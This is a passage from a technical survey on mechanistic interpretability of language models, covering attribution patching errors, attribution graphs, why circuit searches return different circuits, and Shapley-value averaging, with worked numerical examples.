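| Baseline | Repeat the intervention with zero and with the corrupted value | Different question |
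| Frozen or recomputed attention | Repeat the patch with attention patterns fixed, then free | Different question |
| Local slope or finite change | Patch a sample of components exactly and compare | Approximation error |
| Later components held or free | Freeze later components, then release them a layer at a time | Different question |
| Features or heads as units | Add up a graph's edges by head, or patch the whole group | Different question |
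| Error nodes | Check how much influence comes from error nodes | Approximation error |
| Pruning | Find the component's score in the full graph | Approximation error |

The baseline can make an effect larger or smaller. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching depends on the difference between two runs, whereas removal depends on the full value in one run, and that neither effect limits the size of the other. If v were 5 on both prompts, patching it would do nothing, but removing it by setting it to zero would cause a drop of 4.0. If v went from 5 to −5, patching would cause a drop of 8.0, twice as much as removal.

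The test for attention matters when an earlier component affects both q and v. If patching that component moves both to their corrupted values, the output falls by 3.8. With the attention pattern frozen, it falls by 3.2, so 0.6 of the effect depends on the change in attention. An attribution graph leaves out that 0.6 by design, and the omission is an error only if someone reads the graph as showing the component's full effect.

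### When a slope replaces an experiment

Attribution patching applies the gradient estimate from edge attribution patching to whole components. For v, the estimate is exact because the output is linear in v when q is fixed. The slope is 0.8 and v changes by 4, so the estimated effect is 3.2.

It is less accurate for the attention weight, which depends on a score through the softmax function. If the head chooses between two tokens and s is the difference between their scores, then

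q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In the example, s falls from 1.39 to −1.39. The true effect on the output, with v held at 5, is 3.0. The slope at the clean prompt is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8 per unit of s, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2.77 = 2.22, which is about a quarter too low. The error is far larger where the curve is nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where the output changes by 0.993 but the slope at the end point is only 0.034.

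*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the shortcut with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the shortcut's average error varied from 7% of the range of true effects for Gemma-2-2B on a task about comparing years to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11, which helps detect the repeated name, ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the shortcut.

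They correct the estimate by adding a term for curvature:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The correction moved L4H11 up to 12th, but it can overshoot when the change is large. In the worked example it gives 4.06, which is further from 3.0 than the original estimate. Splitting the change into five equal steps and correcting each one gives 3.05. With Pythia-410M on indirect object identification, a single correction also raised the error, from 22% to 47%, and using five steps brought it down to 18%.

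The ratio of the curvature term to the original estimate can help identify unreliable estimates before any exact patching. In the example it is 0.83, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. A better approximation can still leave large errors. On factual recall, errors of 32% to 64% remained after five correction steps, and averaging gradients over ten points did about as well.

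Checking the shortcut on one model also gives little evidence about its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the shortcut with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter not distinguishable from zero.

A few exact measurements on the model can reveal attribution patching's errors and help correct them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components carried 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that many errors on a single prompt had the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly, then shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. On Gemma-2-9B,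 this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts, and using earlier prompts to correct each component's average effect cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion.

Errors in the scores can carry over to the circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small from exact patching scores, simple gradients and gradients averaged over five points. On indirect object identification, circuits from exact scores soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On subject-verb agreement, simple gradients gave a completely unfaithful circuit until it had 1,000 edges, and averaging fixed this. They also point out that simple gradients can't work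 at all when the metric is the divergence from the model's normal output, because this divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient is zero and every component gets a score of zero.

For attribution graphs, the comparison with exact interventions is more limited. Besides the 0.72 correlation between features, Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a feature's influence predicts the change in the output when they switch the feature off. Influence was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the output, which was better than its activation. These experiments, too, kept attention frozen.

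### What later components may do

Both methods can report a "direct" effect, but the term has nearly opposite meanings in the two. A direct path in path patching can run through later MLPs but not later heads, whereas an edge in an attribution graph can run through heads but not through the features that replace the MLPs. To compare the two, a researcher can freeze the MLPs in the patching experiment and drop the part of the graph's edge that runs through attention. Both figures then measure only the effect that travels straight along the residual stream.

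A similar choice arises when researchers test a graph by changing a feature. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. If an experimenter subtracts its contribution at every layer while the model runs, some of the effect may count twice, because the change at layer 2 already alters what the MLP at layer 3 produces. Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this:

- **Constrained patching** calculates the altered MLP outputs once, from the original activations, and fixes them at those values over a chosen range of layers. The model then runs normally from the end of the range. Features inside the range cannot pass on any further effects.
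- **Iterative patching** recalculates the features in the range one layer at a time, so each can respond to changes in earlier ones. This includes the knock-on effects, but small transcoder errors can build up with each recalculation.

A later feature might make up for half of what the head in the worked example loses. Setting v to zero would then lower the final output by 4.0 under constrained patching if the range includes that feature's layer, and by 2.0 if the range stops earlier. Iterative patching would give 2.0 with an accurate transcoder. Moving the end of the range one layer at a time shows where the difference arises. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through other features in layer 13 and later, so their measured effect shrinks once the range covers those layers.

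The strength of the intervention also has to match. Multiplying v by −1, as in the usual test of a graph, would move the output from 4.0 to −4.0, a change of 8.0, which is twice the graph's figure. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing layer normalisation makes the graph's model predict the size of changes poorly over several layers, even when their direction is roughly right. This is easy to check separately by letting normalisation recompute while attention stays fixed.

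### Features, heads and missing pieces

If v consists of two features with values of 3 and 2, their edges in the graph are 2.4 and 1.6. We wouldn't expect either edge alone to match the result of patching the whole head, but we can apply the same two steps as before to their sum, 4.0.

Comparing a part with the whole is especially useful when the part is a learned direction. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it pushes the model towards the other prompt's answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, its scores are typically two to three times those from patching the entire state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For example, a total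 effect of 3.2 might consist of 5.0 from the learned direction and −1.8 from everything else.

Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the network's own effect. They also froze all later attention patterns and found that, inside the network, most of the excess came through attention. A large score for a learned direction may therefore reflect how researchers trained it more than how the network uses it.

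Error nodes can make two methods agree by coincidence. If the transcoder reproduces only 4 of the 5 units of v, the graph assigns 3.2 to the transcoder's features and the other 0.8 to an error node. The features' score then equals the noising effect, but the score is low because the reconstruction is poor, while the noising effect is low because it uses a different baseline. Changing the settings one at a time is therefore worthwhile even when two methods agree.

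The replacement and completeness scores help detect what a graph is missing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used an editing method called MEMIT to change a fact stored in a model, then built graphs with the transcoder trained on the original model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The error nodes probably absorbed what the old transcoder could no longer describe. A component may therefore seem to lose its role only because the transcoder no longer fits the model.

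### Explaining where a head attends

The attribution graph in the worked example gave q no credit because it treated attention as fixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) was an early attempt to trace which features form an attention pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more systematic method and added it to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

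It relies on the fact that an attention score multiplies a query by a key, both of which come from the residual stream. If sparse autoencoders split the stream at each position into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (query feature)ᵀ · W · (key feature) + bias and error terms

where W combines the head's query and key weights. The method credits each product to the pair and doesn't divide it between the query and the key, so there is no order to choose at this stage. It also calculates how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, which makes it possible to compare feature graphs with experiments on heads.

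The earlier graph for "Aunt Sally" showed only that Haiku copied "Sally" from the first sentence. The new method found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the rest. They think the other heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, which is another example of how holding later components fixed can change a result.

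Haiku was also asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question was right, and others when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

These pairs explain a token's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the worked example, a pair of features that adds 2 to the scores of both tokens leaves q at 0.8, even if its contribution looks large. The method also uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only on the prompt in question. Even a complete explanation of q would not determine how to divide the output between q and v, because the head multiplies them.

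### No direct comparison yet

No published study seems to compare path patching and attribution graphs edge by edge on the same model and prompts. The nearest is Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this task in 2023 and found MLP neurons that favour years later than the starting year.

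Goodfire also found features that raise the logits of later years, but some hardly responded to the starting year. One favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14. The original neurons tracked the starting year much more clearly. Part of the difference may come from the selection, because Goodfire chose its features from a graph for one prompt, whereas the earlier study combined results from many. The features may also be narrower units than the neurons. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the transcoder without changing these choices one at a time.

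Researchers can compare methods on a model with a known circuit by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction between any component and its bypass in 99 of them. Noising and denoising agree almost perfectly in models without this interaction, so a comparison there would miss one of the main reasons methods disagree in real models.

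## Choosing which components to keep: why repeated searches return different circuits

To turn the scores from patching or an attribution graph into a circuit, a researcher or a program has to choose which components and edges to keep, and identical scores can lead to different choices. Searches that start from different prompts, settings or random seeds also tend to return different circuits for the same behaviour. Whether this undermines a circuit claim depends on why the circuits differ.

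### From scores to a circuit

The simplest rule is to rank the edges by score and keep the top k. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers score every edge on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually 80%. Edge attribution patching selects circuits this way.

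Ranking scores each edge as if all the others would stay in place, so it can keep an edge while dropping everything that feeds it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits built by ranking edges with EAP-IG, which averages gradients, to ACDC circuits of the same size on a copying task. In Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the ranked circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%.

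ACDC does better because it tests each edge in what remains of the model after earlier deletions, but the small losses from individual deletions add up. For Pythia-1.4B, the threshold for deleting an edge was 0.00063. After more than 78,000 deletions, the finished circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.50 on the same scale, about 800 times the threshold.

Learned masks avoid testing edges one at a time. Every edge gets an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and gradient descent sets all the gates together. In outline, training minimises

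loss = difference from the full model + λ × average gate value

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Two methods of this kind are Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. Both add random noise to the gates during training, so two runs on the same data can end differently. DiscoGP also rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail.

A small example shows how these rules can select different circuits. Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 10. Components A and B can each supply the same 6 units, so having both adds nothing. C supplies 3 units and D supplies 1. We want a circuit of two components, and greedy removal deletes any component whose loss lowers the strength by less than 2 units.

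| Method | Circuit | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top two by noising effect | C and D | 4 |
| Top two by denoising effect | A and B | 6 |
| Greedy removal, testing A before B | B and C | 9 |
| Greedy removal, testing B before A | A and C | 9 |
| Learned mask | A and C, or B and C | 9 |

A and B form an OR gate, so either one is enough to produce the effect. Noising therefore misses both, while denoising keeps both even though only one is needed. Greedy removal finds a good circuit, but it removes whichever of A and B it tests first, because the other still produces the effect. The result again depends on order, which now determines which components appear in the circuit.

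### Heads have no natural order

The same thing happens in a real model. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, but ACDC by default tests them in increasing order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied the order of the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small and repeated the search for the indirect-object circuit with the same threshold.

| Baseline for deleted edges | Edges per circuit, on average | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit |
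|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

Reordering did little harm to the circuits' accuracy, the share of prompts on which they rank the right name above the wrong one. Accuracy averaged 91% with the corrupted-prompt baseline and 88% with the zero baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer the circuit from the default order.

### Four causes of variation

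Besides order, two searches may disagree because there are too few prompts, the model has several ways to do the task, or the task is really several tasks. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern in the results.

| Cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat the search with more prompts | The circuits become more alike |
| Redundancy in the model | Remove one circuit from the full model, then both | The behaviour survives the first removal but not the second |
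| Several mechanisms under one task label | Try each circuit on every type of prompt | A circuit works on the type it came from and fails on others |
| Arbitrary choices of method | Keep the prompts fixed and change one setting | The circuit changes |

The causes can also act together. In the example with A and B, the order of testing changed the circuit only because the model had a spare component. If different orders give different but equally faithful circuits, the model probably has some redundancy. If some orders give much worse circuits, the search method is at fault.

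### Noise from a limited set of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the edge's average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

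This much variation need not matter for strong edges. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 5%. But many edges score close to the cut-off, where small errors determine which ones are kept.

To see how much the circuits change, the researchers drew 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others, and ran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical circuits. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share 72% of their edges.

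Overlap was higher when they generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). Resampling leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time, which may partly explain why it produced the lowest overlap. The resampled circuits also answered differently from the full model on 44% of prompts, so many of them were poor circuits to begin with.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They point out that instability doesn't prove that a model has several valid circuits, because more data or better estimates might remove it.

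### Counting every explanation of a small network

Checking every possible circuit rules out sampling noise as the cause of the variation, but this is feasible only in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own and, on average, 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

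The median number of circuit-and-interpretation pairs rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. None of the networks had only one pair. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of pairs, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, since two circuits that differ by one edge count separately. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, confirms that larger hidden layers bring more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so making a network sparser does not reliably produce a single circuit.

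### Two circuits with little in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used DiscoGP to find a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. With everything outside it set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, and shared 96, or 4% of their combined edges. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

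Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, the second should have kept working. Either both circuits depend on the few edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

Other results in the paper favour a shared core. Twenty searches with the penalty had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone gave an accuracy of over 90%. Three of them were enough for 86.7%:

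input → first MLP → values of head L10H7 → output

When the researchers removed these three edges from the circuits they had found earlier, average accuracy fell to 52%. Circuits with very little overlap therefore relied on the same three edges. Overlap counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when circuits share the few edges that account for most of their performance.

The paper nevertheless concludes that no edge is indispensable. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange for edges in a single chain, because deleting one should already stop whatever passes along the chain. The extra damage from deleting a second must come through other paths that use the same edges.

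The researchers also separated the prompts by the order of the names. When they excluded the three edges, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the mixed prompts, but they found small working circuits for each order alone. But separating the prompts makes the task easier. In sentences with the same name order as the one about Mary and John, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit could succeed without detecting that John occurs twice.

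The three-edge circuit may also get its high score by a method that the full model doesn't use. L10H7 is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the names it attends to. In the circuit, its queries and keys get no input, so it attends equally to every token. John occurs twice and Mary once, so the head should lower John's logit more, which would leave Mary ahead. In the full model, the same head attends to Mary and lowers the logit of the right answer.

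### The existence theorem

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a mathematical reason to expect alternatives. Suppose that keeping edge e adds an amount J(e, x) to the logits on prompt x. The theorem assumes that:

- the effects of edges on the logits simply add up, apart from a small error, and there is no layer normalisation
- the full model prefers its answer by a margin of at least γ on every prompt
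- restricting the model to a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2
- two sets of edges, A and B, have little overlap but nearly equal total effects:

|Σ J(e, x) over A − Σ J(e, x) over B| ≤ δ for every prompt x

Both circuits then give the same answers as the full model, because the preferred answer's logit falls by at most δ and any rival's rises by at most δ. The preferred answer therefore stays ahead by at least γ − 2δ, which is positive.

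The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The third guarantees that each circuit agrees with the full model, and the fourth guarantees that two suitable sets exist. The first rules out the interactions that make results depend on the order of patching.

A separate counting argument is meant to prove that matching sets must exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce the same pattern. Counting one edge for each head and MLP, as the proof does, gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. But if we distinguish ten levels of output on each prompt, 47 prompts already allow 10⁴⁷ patterns. With a larger dataset, the argument no longer guarantees a match, so the evidence for multiple circuits in GPT-2 has to come from the experiments.

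The theorem does identify a real reason searches can return different circuits. A circuit that only has to choose the right name can get the logits quite wrong. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, so on a typical sentence each name's logit can be off by 1.7 without changing the answer. Experiments with Edge Pruning fit this explanation. The least similar pair of indirect-object circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when training rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

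### Every subset of twelve neurons

A threshold can create alternative circuits even when no component is a spare for another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions across three small models, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

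Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. On 17 of the 28 questions, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These separate groups were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but this pattern is expected if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.6. If the lead is 2, any four neurons change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups. If the lead is 4, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven share at least two neurons. The measured effects were close to additive, so many of the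 separate groups probably reflect a small lead more than true redundancy.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. In their task, a list of random words ends by repeating five earlier words, and the model should predict the word that followed them the first time. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with five groups of words, four ranging from rare to common and one mixing them. They used three datasets for each pairing of model and word group, which gave 75 circuits.

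The circuits looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the same group of words had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits for different groups, a small but statistically reliable difference. However, even among circuits for the same group, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three datasets, even though a circuit from one dataset worked about equally well on the others.

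The researchers then took the edges that ACDC had chosen for only one group, added them to the edges chosen for all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the group the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges chosen for at least three of the five groups alone matched the full circuit almost exactly.

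A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt and using memorised pairs. In six of these models, separate tests had confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same procedure found differences in both the edges and their function.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement. They did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component.

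In this study, many edges can substitute for one another, but the models do not seem to contain complete spare circuits, because removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to nearly zero. As in GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests a shared core with interchangeable edges around it. Keeping only the edges that recur in most searches is a practical way to find this core, and it raised the circuits' accuracy by about 5 points.

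### One label, several mechanisms

A search that averages over prompts returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the top 5% of edges from each search and measured faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with no circuit.

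| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

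They then looked for the same problem within ordinary tasks by writing variants that kept the task but changed its length, grammar or subject matter. They tested each circuit on a related variant. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

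The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one circuit may include the other, as with the rare-word circuits in Pythia. Overlap was again a poor indicator of transfer. It was 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer, and it fell only to 0.45 when neither circuit transferred.

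Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested, which is sensible because sampling noise can also make prompts look different.

### Choices made by the researcher

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early warning that a circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. They list six choices:

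- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace the output of a component, an edge or a whole path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove clean information or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. It concludes that a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

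Many studies find a circuit made of edges but test it by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for the edges chosen in all five of their conditions, this more generous test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a component appears to matter. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two possible capitals of a country and picked 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The logit difference depends partly on these neurons being active, but there is no sign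 that they carry information about a particular country. A search that sets components to zero would therefore keep these neurons, while one that substitutes values from corrupted prompts would drop them.

Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring method, the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some of the seven resulting circuits for indirect object identification had almost nothing in common, with overlaps as low as 0.07. But the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. The result therefore shows that these settings can change which circuit is found, but it doesn't show that the model has several good circuits.

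The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the model. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 when the units were heads and MLP blocks, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

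They also compared units of different sizes. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of units by score, then built a task circuit from the units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP blocks, and 4% when they were individual neurons. But removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did, while for heads and MLP blocks the difference was less than 1 point. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neurons.

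A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can therefore be stable because it contains components that the model uses for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A circuit of neurons is more specific to the task, but it may describe only some of the prompts. Researchers can repeat a search to find which components recur, but they need to compare circuits across tasks to tell whether those components explain this task in particular.

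## Averaging over orderings: what Shapley values and straight-line paths settle

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all orders as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. This average, called the Shapley value, is now a standard remedy for order dependence in economics and machine learning.

### How the Shapley value works

Let v(S) be the rise in the logit difference when the components in a set S take their clean values and all the others stay corrupted. With n components, the Shapley value of component i is

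φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the amount i adds once those members are clean.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which game theorists call axioms:

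- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the total effect.
- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same contribution.
- **Null player:** a component that never changes anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the contributions to the sum of two outcomes are the sums of the contributions to each.

Additivity is the least obvious of these, and Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider it harder to defend than efficiency or the null-player axiom. Without it, the other axioms would also allow rules such as dividing the total equally among all players who ever contribute anything. That rule would give a head that adds 0.001 to the logit difference as much credit as a name mover. In circuit work, additivity also makes a head's contribution to the logit difference equal its contribution to Mary's logit minus its contribution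 to John's, and it lets researchers average contributions over prompts.

The Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the causes involved, so it can also be calculated from solo effects and interaction terms. In the trade example, package 1's solo effect is −6,611. Adding half of each two-way term that includes package 1 and a third of the three-way term gives −2,039, which is also package 1's average effect over the six orders.

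### Why economists average

Shorrocks used the Shapley value to divide economic inequality among its causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, call it underused and recommend it more widely.

One of their examples is the function

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃

X₁ contributes β₁X₁ in every order. The term β₃X₂X₃ appears only when both X₂ and X₃ are present, so each gets half of it. X₂ therefore contributes β₂X₂ + ½β₃X₂X₃, and X₃ contributes ½β₃X₂X₃. None of the variables gets the constant β₀, because the calculation divides only the difference from a reference case in which all three are absent.

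The reasons for averaging are mostly practical. The contributions add up to the total, no variable gets a larger share because of its place in the order, and readers can compare the results directly. Audoly and colleagues also praise a study of retirement savings that used a single order in its main text but reported how other orders changed the results.

### What averaging costs

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known method is fast for every case.

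Researchers can estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders. They start from the corrupted run, switch the heads to their clean values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the logit difference changes at each step. One order takes 143 partly patched forward passes, plus the fully corrupted run and the run with all the heads clean. The changes in each order add up exactly to the total change, so the heads' averages over any number of orders do too. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

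With 1,000 prompts and 100 orders for each, the calculation takes about 14 million forward passes, while noising every head once on the same prompts takes 144,000. But a researcher who only wants the average over prompts can draw a separate random order for each prompt, which takes about as many passes as noising. If a head's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 logit across orders and prompts, the standard error of its average is about 0.03 logits.

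If components interact only in pairs, averaging the results from an order and its reverse gives exactly the Shapley value, because each member of a pair comes last in one of the two orders and so receives half of their interaction. This may be why the economists' polar averages came so close to the average over all 24 orders. With an interaction among three components, the match would no longer be exact, because the two orders would assign the interaction to the last and the first of the three and give the middle one no share.

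### When a straight line gives the same answer

On a straight line from a baseline x′ to the final values x, the integral that Harrison and colleagues used becomes

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

which is the change in the cause multiplied by the average slope along the line. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m points. Each point needs one forward and one backward pass, however many causes there are, so this is usually much cheaper than sampling orders.

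The two methods agree whenever F is a sum of terms that each contain either a single cause or a product of different causes. In a product of k causes that all start at zero, each cause's slope grows as αᵏ⁻¹, which averages 1/k, so each cause gets an equal share, as it does under the Shapley value. If the causes start elsewhere, we can write each one as its starting value plus its change and multiply out. In the earlier attention head, the straight line gives 1.8 to the attention weight q and 2.0 to the value v, the same as the average of both orders.

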